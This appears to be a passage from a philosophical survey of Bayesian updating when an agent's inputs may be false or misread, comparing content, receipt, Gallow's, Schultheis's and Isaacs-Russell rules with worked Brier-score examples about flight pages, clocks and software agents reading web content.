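The proof assumes true inputs when Pettigrew and Briggs score a pair. In each state, they use the posterior that the agent plans to adopt after learning the cell that is *true* there. If the flight left late, they use the posterior for "late". But if the status page can be wrong, the agent may have the posterior for "on time" even though the flight left late.

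Suppose the agent thinks a late flight is equally likely to land before or after noon. Here are its credences, along with those of a rival that conditionalises:

| | On time, before noon | On time, after noon | Late, before noon | Late, after noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's prior | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Agent after "on time" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent after "late" | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
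| Rival's prior | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Rival after "on time" | 0.443 | 0.557 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival after "late" | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The total Brier scores over the four possibilities are:

| Page | Flight | Agent | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On time" | Left on time, lands before noon | 1.260 | 1.259 |
| "On time" | Left on time, lands after noon | 0.860 | 0.851 |
| "Late" | Left late | 1.640 | 1.628 |
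| "On time" | Left late | 2.660 | 2.635 |
| "Late" | Left on time, lands before noon | 2.040 | 2.138 |
| "Late" | Left on time, lands after noon | 2.040 | 1.958 |

The rival does better whenever the page is right, as the theorem requires, but worse if the page shows "late" when the flight left on time and lands before noon.

Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a separate mistake in Pettigrew and Briggs's claim that no rival could match a conditionalising pair in every state and beat it in some. Conditionalisation doesn't constrain how the agent responds to a proposition with a prior credence of 0, so the agent could plan to respond by becoming certain of something incompatible with that proposition. If the proposition turned out to be true, the agent would do worse than a rival that believed it. Nielsen fixes this by requiring the plan to give a credence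 of 1 to whatever the agent learns. The theorem about plans that don't conditionalise still stands. Rescorla, in *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, extends the Dutch book argument to false propositions that had an initial probability of 0.

### The prior as a weighted average of posteriors

Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, removes the assumption of true inputs in two steps. The first is to argue that the agent's prior p must be a weighted average of the posteriors p₁ to pₙ that it might end up with:

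p(X) = λ₁p₁(X) + … + λₙpₙ(X), for every proposition X

The weights λᵢ can't be negative, must add up to 1, and must be the same for every proposition. Pettigrew calls this the Weak General Reflection Principle.

He proves that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against an agent that violates the principle, using the same bets whichever posterior the agent adopts. He also proves that some other prior and set of posteriors do better than the agent's in every state, whichever posterior the agent has there. An agent that satisfies the principle avoids both problems.

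Pettigrew's proof of the accuracy result covers every score that Pettigrew and Briggs allow, but there is a short argument for the Brier score. If the prior isn't a weighted average of the posteriors, then some bet is worth less by the prior than by any of the posteriors. Write d for the bet's payoffs in the various states, and p·d for its expected value by the prior. Now add a small multiple ε of the payoffs to the prior's credences in the states, and subtract the same amounts from each posterior's. The total Brier score changes by

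2ε(p·d − pᵢ·d) + 2ε²(d·d)

The first term is negative for every posterior pᵢ, and if ε is small enough it outweighs the second. The actual state of the world has dropped out of the formula, so the improvement doesn't depend on whether the input was true. (If the change pushes a credence below 0 or above 1, moving it back to that limit only makes it more accurate.)

The second step is to derive conditionalisation. Suppose the agent will become certain of exactly one of the propositions E₁ to Eₙ, and will adopt pⱼ if it becomes certain of Eⱼ. Pettigrew assumes that no two of these propositions can be true together, and that each posterior is certain of its own proposition, so that pⱼ(Eⱼ) = 1. It follows that pᵢ(Eⱼ) = 0 whenever i and j differ. Applying the weighted average to Eⱼ gives

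p(Eⱼ) = Σᵢ λᵢpᵢ(Eⱼ) = λⱼpⱼ(Eⱼ) = λⱼ

so each weight equals the prior credence in the corresponding proposition. Applying the weighted average to "X and Eⱼ" gives

p(X and Eⱼ) = Σᵢ λᵢpᵢ(X and Eⱼ) = λⱼpⱼ(X and Eⱼ) = p(Eⱼ)pⱼ(X)

The last step replaces λⱼ with p(Eⱼ) and uses the fact that pⱼ is certain of Eⱼ. If p(Eⱼ) is above 0, dividing by it gives

pⱼ(X) = p(X and Eⱼ) / p(Eⱼ) = p(X | Eⱼ)

which is conditionalisation. Nothing in the derivation requires Eⱼ to be true when the agent becomes certain of it.

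In the flight example, if the page shows "on time", the agent plans to assign credence 0.4 to an on-time departure with a landing before noon and 0.6 to an on-time departure with a landing after noon. If the page shows "late", it plans to rule out an on-time departure. Any weighted average of these posteriors therefore also splits the credence in an on-time departure 0.4 to 0.6. The prior splits it equally, so the plan violates the principle.

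The weighted-average principle derives from van Fraassen's original Reflection principle, under which an agent defers to its own later credences. Rescorla observes in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that most philosophers find that principle implausible. In a well-known counterexample by David Christensen, someone has taken a drug that will soon make her confident that she can fly, so Reflection requires her to be confident of it now.

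Pettigrew replies that his principle implies only that her present and future credences are jointly irrational, which seems right, because the future ones are irrational. He has no firm view about whether a person is irrational if her evidence permits either of two sets of credences and she always has one set in the evening and the other in the morning. Such a person violates the principle even though both sets are permissible.

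### Certainties that overlap

Pettigrew's derivation no longer requires true inputs, but it still requires that the propositions the agent might become certain of exclude each other. If they can be true together, pᵢ may give Eⱼ some credence, and λⱼ need not equal p(Eⱼ). The weights must also add up to 1, so the agent must initially be certain that one of the propositions is true. The propositions must therefore still form a partition, at least according to the agent's prior.

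The tracking tool's possible reports about the three depots do not form a partition. Conditionalising on any of them raises the agent's credence in depot 2, so no weighted average of the posteriors can equal the prior. A bookmaker could therefore make the agent lose money whatever the tool returned.

In *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, Gallow argues that cases like this reveal a conflict within the Dutch book argument. Whether a bookmaker can exploit an agent depends partly on what the agent might have learned instead, but as philosophers usually understand conditionalisation, the right posterior depends only on the prior and what the agent did learn. Someone who thinks the possible evidence can overlap can't accept both this view and the claim that exposure to a sure loss is irrational. According to Gallow, Lewis avoided the conflict by holding that an ideally rational agent's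 possible evidence always forms a partition. Nielsen assumes a partition for his own theorems but doesn't think the assumption is defensible.

### Superconditionalisation

An agent may not have had a prior credence in what it becomes certain of. For example, it may never have considered that a flight could leave on time and then turn back. Superconditionalisation extends conditionalisation to these cases. The agent's plan satisfies it if some probability function over a set of possibilities agrees with all the agent's prior credences, and each posterior comes from conditioning that function on one cell of a partition of those possibilities. The agent need not have had a credence in any of the cells.

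Pettigrew had already argued for this requirement in separate work on agents that learn logic and mathematics. There, the possibilities are whatever the agent regards as possible, which can include logical contradictions it hasn't noticed. But he compared plans only in possibilities that the agent still accepts after it updates. Staffel and De Bona call this pseudo-factivity. In the flight example, it would mean ignoring the case where the agent gains 0.32 by wrongly becoming certain that the flight left on time.

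Staffel and De Bona argue, against a possible defence of pseudo-factivity, that an agent certain of E still has reason to care what happens if E is false. Rational agents know they sometimes make mistakes, even when they can't find them, so they have reason to want a plan that works in the possibilities they will wrongly rule out. Staffel and De Bona extend Pettigrew's weighted-average theorems to this setting and prove that a plan superconditionalises if the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors and each posterior is compatible with certainty in its own cell.

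The condition about certainty is essential. Staffel and De Bona point out that an agent that planned never to change its credences would also satisfy the weighted-average principle, since its prior would trivially be an average of its posteriors.

The result covers careless mistakes as well as blameless ones. In one of Staffel and De Bona's examples, a father miscalculates the strength of a tree and becomes certain that it will hold a swing. Under superconditionalisation, he should update on his wrong answer, and he builds the swing. Some people may accept this as right from his point of view, while others may think the framework shouldn't apply to mathematical errors. Staffel and De Bona also consider adding separate norms for when an agent may become certain. Even the factive rule needs such norms, because without them someone could conditionalise on a lucky guess. Adding these norms seems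 the most useful approach for an agent that reads web pages, since the main danger is that it becomes certain of a page's content at all.

### Whether to become certain at all

Rescorla, Pettigrew, and Staffel and De Bona take the agent's new certainty as given and work out what its other credences should be. Schoenfield's theorem covers all the credences the agent should adopt after receiving an input, including its credence in the input's content. So an agent could accept that it should conditionalise on a page's content *if* it becomes certain of that content, and still decline to become certain.

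Suppose the status page says "on time" for 90% of flights that left on time and 60% of those that left late. The expected Brier scores for "the flight left on time" are:

| Not reading | Conditioning on the content | Conditioning on receipt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.143 |

All three plans satisfy the weighted-average principle for the agent's credences about the flight. The Dutch book and dominance arguments therefore don't rule out conditioning on the content, although the agent should expect this plan to be less accurate than not reading.

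The dominance argument doesn't fully hold the certainty fixed either. The earlier rival failed to beat the agent in every case, but it succeeds if its credences after "late" are changed to 0.05, 0, 0.475 and 0.475. It then keeps a little credence that the flight left on time. In fact, no rival that is certain of "late" after reading it can win in every case:

- If the flight left on time, the rival's posterior after "late" can't score better than the agent's. The agent already divides its credence equally between the two late possibilities, which gives the best Brier score available to someone who has wrongly ruled out an on-time departure. The rival's prior must therefore be more accurate than the agent's prior in both on-time possibilities.
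- An equal division also gives the best average score over the two late possibilities. The rival's prior must therefore be more accurate on average there too.
- The agent's prior would then expect the rival's prior to be more accurate than itself, which strict propriety rules out.

The case against conditioning on the content is stronger if the agent also has credences about what the page will say. Before reading, its credence that the page will be wrong is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. After reading, it is certain that what the page says is true, so its credence that the page is wrong is 0 whichever answer it read, and its earlier credence of 0.20 can't be an average of its possible later ones. The agent would pay 0.20 for a bet that the page is wrong and then give the bet away after reading, so it is certain to lose 0.20. By Pettigrew's theorem, some other prior and set of posteriors is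 also more accurate than the agent's in every case.

The agent could avoid this loss by conditionalising on "the flight left on time" and nothing else. But its credence that the page shows "on time" would then be 0.9, even with the page in front of it. An agent that keeps a transcript can do better by applying Pettigrew's derivation to what it received. The propositions "I received 'on time'" and "I received 'late'" form a partition, and the agent becomes certain of one of them. The derivation then implies that the agent should conditionalise on that proposition.

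An agent reading a web page usually has to decide how confident to be in what the page says, and the arguments for conditionalising on falsehoods don't imply that it should become certain. They are more useful when the agent is already certain. For example, a user may tell the agent to assume that the flight left on time, or an earlier step may have stored this as a fact and discarded the page. The agent should then have a credence of 0.5 that the flight will land before noon. But if the agent is certain of the stored claim and later finds a page reporting a late departure, conditionalising on having received that page can't lower its credence that the flight left on time.

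## Agents that can misread their inputs

To condition on having received an input, an agent has to identify the input correctly. An agent processing a scanned invoice might misread a 3 as an 8 and then condition on having received a figure that isn't on the page. Schoenfield's theorem assumes that the agent updates as planned, so it doesn't cover an agent that ends up with the credences it planned for a different input.

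### Evidence that does not identify itself

Evidence externalism is the view that an agent's evidence may fail to settle what its evidence is. Evidence internalists hold that whenever an agent's evidence is E, E entails that the agent's evidence is E. The standard example is again Williamson's unmarked clock. Schultheis's *Accurate Updating* describes a viewer who glimpses the clock at 4:05. Her evidence is that the time is between 4:04 and 4:06. Had she looked at 4:06, her evidence would have been that the time was between 4:05 and 4:07. Since she can't rule out that it is 4:06, she can't rule out that this is her evidence now. She may therefore try to condition on her evidence but mistakenly condition on the time being between 4:05 and 4:07.

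The usual argument for externalism is that every way of gathering information is fallible, including the ways people find out about their own minds. Someone may feel cold while her capacity to detect the feeling misfires and indicates that she doesn't. Her evidence doesn't include the claim that she doesn't feel cold, because the claim is false, but she has no reason to suspect an error.

Gallow gives an internalist reply, using a game in which a ball is under one of three cups. A player who peeks under cup 1 might learn that the ball isn't there. If she had peeked under cup 2 instead, she might have learned that the ball wasn't under cup 2, and these two pieces of evidence overlap. The internalist answers that she also learns how her own credences have changed. She can't have made both changes, so her possible total evidence forms a partition. Externalists deny that people can always observe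 their own credences this well.

Schwarz argues that the viewer in the clock case should expect to respond to the wrong evidence some of the time. Each position of the hand gives her different evidence, so if her credences always matched her evidence, they would track the hand's exact position. Her eyesight isn't good enough for that. Schwarz admits that the argument isn't conclusive, since one could imagine a viewer whose credences always match her evidence but who doesn't know what her credences are. That viewer could find her evidence hard to identify even though she always responds to it correctly.

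### Adopting a rule and following it

Bronfman's *Conditionalization and not Knowing that One Knows* (2014) argues that conditionalisation goes wrong for an agent that can gain evidence without being in a position to know that it has. Bronfman proposes comparing only rules the agent can competently follow but, as Schoenfield objected, this would leave a messy rule that varied from agent to agent.

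The restriction rules out even more in the clock case. Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, suppose that when the hand is at position n, the viewer may respond as she had planned to for n − 1, n or n + 1. She can be sure of following a rule only if it prescribes the same credences at all three positions. This holds for every n, and these groups of three overlap, so the rule must prescribe the same credences all round the dial, and she learns nothing from looking. The restriction therefore excludes both ordinary conditionalisation and conditioning on receipt.

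Schultheis avoids this result by distinguishing adopting a rule from following it. An agent adopts a rule if it plans to use the rule, and follows the rule if it ends up with the credences the rule prescribes. She defines a rule's actual inaccuracy in a state as the inaccuracy of the credences the agent would have there if it adopted the rule.

This way of scoring doesn't require excluding the truth rule, which makes an agent certain of every truth. Any agent can adopt it, but few should. Isaacs and Russell imagine a parent who wants to predict whether her daughter will be cranky in the evening. The daughter is usually in a good mood if she has napped and often cranky if she hasn't. If the parent tried to follow the truth rule, she would become certain of the more probable mood and would sometimes be wrong. She does better by planning to conditionalise on whether her daughter napped, which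 she can reliably observe.

### Gallow's rule

Gallow compares an agent that may misread its evidence to someone in a windowless room with a screen and four buttons, numbered 1 to 4 and arranged in a circle. The screen shows one of these numbers, and she tries to press the matching button. Each button changes her credences in a way she has chosen beforehand. But her hands shake, so she sometimes presses a neighbouring button, and she can't tell when this happens.

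Pressing button 2 could make her certain that the screen showed 2. This amounts to conditioning on receipt, and it makes her certain of a falsehood whenever she presses the button by mistake. Pressing it could instead make her certain that she pressed button 2, which would always be true. Gallow objects that she shouldn't be certain of this, because her only reasons for believing it are statistical.

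His own answer starts from what she controls. She can't choose how often her hand slips, but she can choose the credences Rₑ that each button e produces. Let "input f" mean that the screen showed f. The expected inaccuracy of her choices is

Σ p(input f) × p(button e | input f) × (expected inaccuracy of Rₑ given input f), summed over all e and f

As in Greaves and Wallace's proof, she can find the best credences for each button separately. In the terms for button e, p(input f) × p(button e | input f) equals p(button e) × p(input f | button e). These terms therefore add up to p(button e) times the expected inaccuracy of Rₑ, calculated using this average:

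Σ p(input f | button e) × p(· | input f), summed over all f

The average is itself a probability function, so strict propriety implies that the best choice of Rₑ is the average itself. This is Gallow's rule. When an agent updates as if its input were e, its new credence in H should be

Σ p(input f | agent updates as if on e) × p(H | input f)

The agent considers each input it might actually have received, works out what it would believe if it were sure of that input, and averages the results. Gallow proves this for every strictly proper score that adds up the scores of individual credences, as long as each individual score depends only on the credence and whether the proposition is true.

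In his example, a clock hand is equally likely to be in any of four positions. The viewer responds to the right position 80% of the time and to each of its neighbours 10% of the time. If she updates as if the hand were at 2, her credences should be 0.8 in position 2, 0.1 in each of positions 1 and 3, and 0 in position 4. Her credence that she updated this way should be only 0.66, because the rule does not make her certain of her own response.

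If an agent is sure that it never misreads its input, the probability that its input was e, given that it updates as if on e, is 1. The average then has only one term, so Gallow's rule becomes conditioning on having received e. If each input also arrives exactly when its content is true, the rule is ordinary conditionalisation on that content.

Gallow's rule can also give the same result as Jeffrey's. Suppose a piece of cloth is equally likely to be blue, violet or green. In dim light, a viewer takes it for blue 70% of the time if it is blue, 20% if it is violet and 10% if it is green. If she takes it for blue, Gallow's rule gives her credences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the three colours. Jeffrey's rule takes these credences as given, while Gallow's derives them from how often she takes each colour for blue.

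An agent can't use the rule for the biased inquiries that Salow objected to, because the average of the credences it might produce, weighted by their probabilities, equals the prior. The rule is also simpler than one would expect from Schoenfield's reply to Bronfman. Agents end up with different credences because they make different mistakes, but the same formula applies to all of them. In the 2021 published version of the paper, Gallow presents the argument in terms of learning dispositions and claims that anyone whose dispositions maximise expected accuracy will follow the rule.

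### Plans without evidence

Gallow's rule still requires a list of the inputs the agent might receive, but Isaacs and Russell don't need one. They consider what credences the agent would have in each state of the world if it adopted a given plan, and ask which plan has the highest expected accuracy.

In Isaacs and Russell's main model, an agent plans which credences to adopt in each state. It then guesses which state it is in and adopts the credences it planned for the guessed state. The guess may be wrong, but the agent has a prior probability for each combination of state and guess. Isaacs and Russell prove that the best credences to plan for state t are the prior probabilities of the states given that the agent guesses t.

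They apply this to a man waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person through the door is equally likely to be his friend or a similar-looking stranger. If it is his friend, he always recognises her. If it is the stranger, he mistakes her for his friend half the time. Some externalists would say that he has conclusive evidence when he sees his friend and no relevant evidence when he sees the stranger. On that view, he should plan to be certain that it is his friend when he sees her, and to stay at 1/2 when he sees the stranger.

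He may see his friend and guess "friend" (probability 1/2), see a stranger and guess "friend" (1/4), or see a stranger and guess "stranger" (1/4). Two thirds of his "friend" guesses are right, so the best credence to plan for seeing his friend is 2/3. He guesses "stranger" only when he sees a stranger, so the best plan for seeing a stranger is to be certain that the person isn't his friend.

| Plan | Credence after guessing "friend" | Credence after guessing "stranger" | Expected Brier score |
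|---|---|---|---|
| Match the supposed evidence | 1 | 0.5 | 0.313 |
| Ignore who comes in | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Best plan | 0.67 | 0 | 0.167 |

Planning to match the supposed evidence is worse than not looking. The best plan makes the agent certain only when he sees the stranger, which is the case where the externalist says he has no evidence. When he guesses "friend", he becomes more confident without ruling out either possibility, so he hasn't conditionalised on any proposition about who came in.

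Isaacs and Russell therefore do not assume that every model contains evidence. They prove that conditionalising on a given partition of the states is the best plan exactly when two conditions hold. The agent's guess must always fall in the same cell as the true state, and within a cell, the probability of each guess must not depend on which state is true. Some partition meets both conditions in the example of the parent who can see whether her daughter napped, but none does in the clock example.

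In *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, Schwarz doubts that the idea of a guess helps. Someone who conditionalises doesn't seem to guess which state she is in, and even if some plans require such a guess, it is unclear why they should all involve the same one. Isaacs and Russell's paper answers part of this. The guess can be a calculating device that represents how often an agent in one state ends up with the credences it had planned for another, so it need not be a real mental event.

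They compare their project to designing a robot from a limited stock of parts and choosing the arrangement that produces the most accurate beliefs. That seems a natural way to think about software agents. A developer can measure how often an agent misreads scanned figures by testing it on documents with known contents, then choose how much the agent should trust its own readings.

### Schultheis's continuity argument

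Schultheis considers a dilemma that Schoenfield's theorem seems to create for externalists. Either conditionalisation isn't the rational rule, or the rational rule isn't the one with the highest expected accuracy. She argues that the theorem doesn't establish this, because it shows only that *following* the receipt rule is more accurate than following the content rule. An externalist can accept that and deny that *adopting* the receipt rule is more accurate, since the agent may misidentify its evidence. But she thinks the dilemma is real, and gives a different argument for it. (Some externalists still reject the dilemma, including Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*.)

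Her model uses a guess function, which specifies what the agent takes its evidence to be in each state. This guess is about the agent's evidence, whereas in Isaacs and Russell's model it is about the state of the world. She assumes that an agent that adopts a rule applies it to the guess. If the agent guesses E, the three rules she discusses lead it to conditionalise on different propositions:

- the content rule, on E
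- the receipt rule, on "my evidence is E"
- her own rule, which she calls Accurate Metaconditionalization, on "my evidence is E and I identified it correctly".

Let x be an agent's credence that it will identify its evidence correctly. She proves that if x is high enough, the agent will expect her rule to be more accurate than the content rule. The proof holds fixed what the agent believes on the supposition that it identifies its evidence correctly, and what it believes on the supposition that it doesn't, so changing x changes only the weight of each supposition.

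At x = 1, the agent is certain that it will make no mistakes, so it expects to follow any rule it adopts. Schoenfield's theorem then applies, and conditioning on receipt has lower expected inaccuracy than conditioning on content. Her rule gives the same credences as the receipt rule at x = 1, because the agent is already certain of the added clause.

When x falls slightly below 1, her rule's credences don't change, because they are calculated on the assumption that the agent has identified its evidence correctly. Their expected inaccuracy changes in proportion to x, because only the weights on the states change. The content rule's credences may change, but they change smoothly near x = 1, because each is a ratio of two quantities that vary in proportion to x, and the denominator isn't 0 at x = 1. If the score is also continuous, neither rule's expected inaccuracy can jump, so her rule must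 keep its advantage over some range of x below 1.

The theorem requires that, at x = 1, the agent gives positive credence to each E it might have as evidence and to having that E as its evidence. The content and receipt rules must also disagree in some state where the agent identifies its evidence correctly. The argument doesn't assume that evidence is true or that agents have special insight into their evidence, so it applies to false web pages as well as to the clock.

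The same argument seems to work for the plain receipt rule, because its credences also vary smoothly near x = 1. The clause "and I identified it correctly" makes the proof simpler, but even without it, an agent that rarely misreads its inputs should expect the receipt rule to beat the content rule.

### What happens as misreadings become more common

The theorem doesn't determine how confident the agent has to be, so we need a particular case. Suppose a dial has sixty equally probable positions. The agent reads the correct position with probability 1 − q, one position too high with probability q/2, and one position too low with probability q/2. As in Williamson's clock, the evidence at each position is that the hand is there or one position to either side. The Brier scores below cover the agent's credences in all sixty positions.

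The content rule gives credence 1/3 to the position the agent reads and to each of its neighbours. The true position is always one of these three, so the rule scores 0.667 whatever q is. The receipt rule makes the agent certain of the position it reads, so it scores 0 if the reading is right and 2 if it is wrong, an average of 2q. Schultheis's rule gives the same credences about the hand as the receipt rule here, because "my evidence is E" already determines where the hand is. Gallow's rule gives credence 1 − q to the position the agent reads and q/2 to each neighbour.

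| Probability of misreading (q) | Content rule | Receipt rule and Schultheis's rule | Gallow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.185 |
| 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.340 |
| 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 1/2 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.625 |
| 2/3 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.667 |

Schultheis's rule beats the content rule if the agent is more than two-thirds confident of reading the dial correctly. That threshold depends on how far off the misreadings are. If the content of a misreading always excluded the true position, the content rule would score 1.333 after each mistake, and the threshold would fall to 50%. Schultheis says that in some models of the clock any confidence above 50% is enough.

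The last row is Isaacs and Russell's case, where the agent is equally likely to read the true position or either neighbour. They found that the best plan in this case is to conditionalise on the content. This surprised Schwarz, because the plan they prove to be best in general looks more like Gallow's rule. Both results hold because, as the table shows, the two rules give the same credences when q is 2/3. The content rule is too cautious when the agent misreads the dial less often than that.

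The receipt rule and Schultheis's rule give different results only when the chance of a misreading depends on the hypothesis. Suppose a site labels 90% of safe software libraries and 20% of unsafe ones "safe", and labels the rest "unsafe". An agent reads these labels from screenshots, and its prior that a library is safe is 0.5. It always reads the labels of safe libraries correctly. But someone has blurred the labels of unsafe libraries, so the agent mistakes one label for the other with probability q when a library is unsafe.

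The last column of the next table is for an agent that conditions on the fact that it read the label as "safe" or "unsafe". The scores are for the claim "the library is safe". An agent that ignored the labels would score 0.250.

| Probability of misreading an unsafe library's label (q) | Content rule | Receipt rule | Schultheis's rule | Conditioning on the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
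| 0.1 | 0.180 | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.145 |
| 0.3 | 0.240 | 0.185 | 0.194 | 0.177 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.225 | 0.249 | 0.202 |

Schultheis's rule always beats the content rule here, but does worse than the receipt rule as misreadings become more common. Suppose q = 0.5 and the agent reads "safe". The library is then safe with probability 0.64, but the receipt rule gives a credence of 0.82 because it leaves out the "unsafe" labels that the agent misreads as "safe". Schultheis's rule leaves those out too, along with the "safe" labels that the agent would have misread as "unsafe". These "safe" labels all belong to unsafe libraries, so leaving them out raises the credence to 0.90.

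Gallow's rule gives 0.62 after "safe" and scores 0.204. It falls slightly short of the best score because its derivation assumes that the chance of a misreading depends only on the input, but here it also depends on whether the library is safe. This could matter for an agent that measures its error rates on ordinary documents and then reads documents designed to be misread.

### Conditioning on one's own reading

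Conditioning on the reading does best in both examples, which raises the question of whether every agent that may misread its inputs should do so. Schultheis calls this rule Guess Conditionalization. Greaves and Wallace's proof seems to support the rule, because the agent makes exactly one guess in each state, so the propositions "my guess is E" form a partition.

She objects that the proof would then assume that the agent can't be wrong about its own guess. To condition on "my guess is E", the agent has to identify its guess, and externalists should say that it can get this wrong too. It would need a second guess about what its first guess was. If the second guess can be mistaken, the agent may adopt the rule and fail to follow it, and the proof no longer shows that adopting the rule is best.

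This objection holds for an agent that carries out the rule by inspecting its own guess. But the agent could instead work out in advance which credences to adopt if it takes the label to be "safe" and which to adopt if it takes it to be "unsafe". If it later takes the label to be "safe", it adopts the credences prepared for that case. It doesn't have to form a view about what its guess was, just as the person in Gallow's room doesn't have to know which button she pressed for the button to work.

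Schultheis makes the same assumption about her own rule. She supposes that an agent adopting the rule will apply it to its first guess and end up with the credences prescribed for that guess. If we allow this for her rule, it seems arbitrary not to allow it for a rule that attaches different credences to the same guesses. She considers this reply in a footnote and accepts that an agent need not always use a second guess, but she answers that her objection requires only that an agent trying to follow the rule sometimes fails.

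An agent might read "safe" correctly and then use the credences it had prepared for "unsafe". We can treat this as another kind of misreading. If we define the agent's reading as the prepared set of credences it ends up using, the possible readings still partition the possibilities, and the best credences to put in each set are the prior conditional on the agent using that set. The agent needs to know how often it makes each mistake, but not when it has made one. The agent also doesn't have to become certain of what it read. Gallow's rule leaves the agent unsure how it updated, and Isaacs and Russell's model doesn't cover credences about the guess.

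The defence fails for an agent that may end up with credences it hadn't prepared for any reading. Gallow calls such agents extremely modest and has no advice for them. Isaacs and Russell describe a woman whose brother has entered a music competition. If he wins, he has a 90% chance of getting into the school he wants, but she is so emotionally involved that she ends up with a credence of 0, 0.5 or 1, whatever she aims for. If he wins, certainty that he will get in has an expected Brier penalty of 0.1, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 0.5, so by that measure she should aim for certainty. Under the logarithmic score, certainty has an infinite expected penalty, so she should aim for 0.5. Strict propriety no longer determines which plan is best, because she can't reach 0.9, the credence with the best expected score under every strictly proper rule.

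## Arguments for keeping ordinary conditionalisation

Several philosophers accept Schoenfield's theorem about expected accuracy but still think that an agent whose evidence is E should conditionalise on E rather than on the fact that E is its evidence. Part of their reason is that conditionalising on E better fits everyday judgements about what evidence supports. As Zendejas Medina points out, "it is raining" does little to support "I have evidence about the weather", because rain is not strongly connected with anybody's state of mind. Yet an agent that conditionalises on having learned that it is raining becomes certain that it has evidence about the weather.

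He defines an agent's evidence as the strongest proposition that its experiences enable it to take for granted in its reasoning. The content of a web page may or may not meet this definition, and the difference matters a great deal for an agent that retrieves text.

### When an agent must carry out its plan

Zendejas Medina calls evidence E transparent if the agent is certain in advance that it will learn E exactly when E is true, and opaque otherwise. He illustrates opaque evidence with a person about to open her eyes. If she sees a real hand, she learns that she has a hand. If a demon is deceiving her, she learns only that she seems to see a hand, which would also be true if the hand were real. In the demon case, ordinary conditionalisation leaves her unsure whether the hand is real. Conditioning on receipt makes her certain that she is being deceived, which seems far too strong a conclusion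 to draw from seeing what looks like an ordinary hand.

He thinks the standard arguments misuse plans. Greaves and Wallace's accuracy argument and Lewis's Dutch book argument both need the premise that a rational agent carries out its best plan. That premise can't hold for every plan, because the truth rule is the best plan of all and an agent isn't irrational for failing to become omniscient.

The premise therefore needs a restriction, and there are two natural candidates:

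- An agent that learns E must carry out its best plan for the case where it *learns* E.
- An agent that learns E must carry out its best plan for the case where E is *true*.

The requirement about learning E and the requirement about E being true agree when evidence is transparent. When it is opaque, Schoenfield's and Hild's arguments for conditioning on having received E depend on the requirement about learning E. Zendejas Medina rejects that requirement and keeps the one about E being true.

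He uses poker as an analogy. Before the next card is dealt, a player correctly decides that raising is the best plan if she has the best hand. The card gives her the best hand, but she can't see her opponents' hands, and their behaviour suggests that one of them has a stronger one. She doesn't have to raise, because she hasn't learned that the plan's condition holds. Similarly, the deceived person has learned that she seems to see a hand, but not that this is all she has learned, so she doesn't have to carry out her plan for the case in which it is all she has learned.

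He also derives his requirement from two principles. If what an agent learns rules out none of the states where E is true, its preferences among plans for E should stay the same. If its evidence entails E, it should carry out the plan for E that it now prefers. Learning E satisfies both conditions. Suppose someone decides that a raincoat is better than an umbrella if it rains, but then takes the umbrella because she has learned that it is raining. She made a mistake either in her plan or in abandoning it.

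### Two arguments from the corrected requirement

Greaves and Wallace compare complete plans, which prescribe credences for every cell of a partition. Opaque evidence may overlap, so plans for E₁, E₂ and so on may not combine into a complete plan. Zendejas Medina therefore evaluates the plan for each E separately.

Take two complete plans that prescribe the same credences if E is false. If E is true, one prescribes credences x and the other prescribes credences y. The parts of their expected inaccuracy that come from states where E is false cancel out. What remains for x is

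Σ p(s) × I(x, s), summed over the states s where E is true

As in Greaves and Wallace's proof, this is lowest when x is p(· | E). So the best plan for E is to conditionalise on E, and an agent that learns E must carry it out. The proof assumes that preferences between complete plans follow expected value. It also assumes that if an agent prefers one act to another in every cell of a partition, it prefers the complete plan made up of the preferred acts.

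His other argument relies on preferences between bets instead of accuracy. Suppose an agent learns E and ends up with a credence r in H, where r differs from p(H | E). It is then offered a bet that costs r and pays 1 if H is true. The agent is now indifferent between buying and declining. But before it learned E, it strictly preferred one of these options on the condition that E is true, and it has learned nothing that could justify changing that preference. This argument will suit people who doubt that accuracy is what makes credences rational.

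The main objection is that the accuracy calculation covers every state where E is true, even those where the agent wouldn't learn E. Zendejas Medina accepts that he is asking how best to respond to E being true, while Schoenfield is asking how best to respond to having learned E.

The difference can cost money. In the example of the search engine that prefers to show passes, an agent whose whole evidence is that a library passed audit A has credence 1/2 that the library passed both audits, when it should have 1/3. If it pays 0.40 for a bet that returns 1 when the library passed both, it loses 0.067 on average.

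Under Zendejas Medina's requirement, an agent that can see its search results need not follow its plan, because it has learned more than the plan's condition. In his example, someone plans to sell a lottery ticket if offered $100, then learns both that she has the offer and that the ticket has won. She may reconsider because she has learned more than that she has the offer. Likewise, an agent that knows it received a page about audit A from this search engine should use its plan for receiving that page. Its evidence is then transparent, and the two rules give the same result.

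His arguments don't require E to be true, and he stays neutral on whether evidence can be false. If a fraudster's account number were part of an agent's evidence, the agent would have to become certain of it. His definition of evidence prevents this, because an agent that knows its sources plant false documents can't take a page's content for granted. Its evidence is at most that the page contains certain words.

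Another possible objection is that the deceived person can't follow the rule, since she can't tell whether her evidence is that she has a hand or only that she seems to see one. Zendejas Medina replies that externalists don't expect rational norms always to provide guidance. He regards Gallow's rule as a standard for agents that may fail to carry out their plans, and his own as one for ideal agents that lack only information. This distinction is reasonable, but a developer still has to give an agent a procedure it can carry out.

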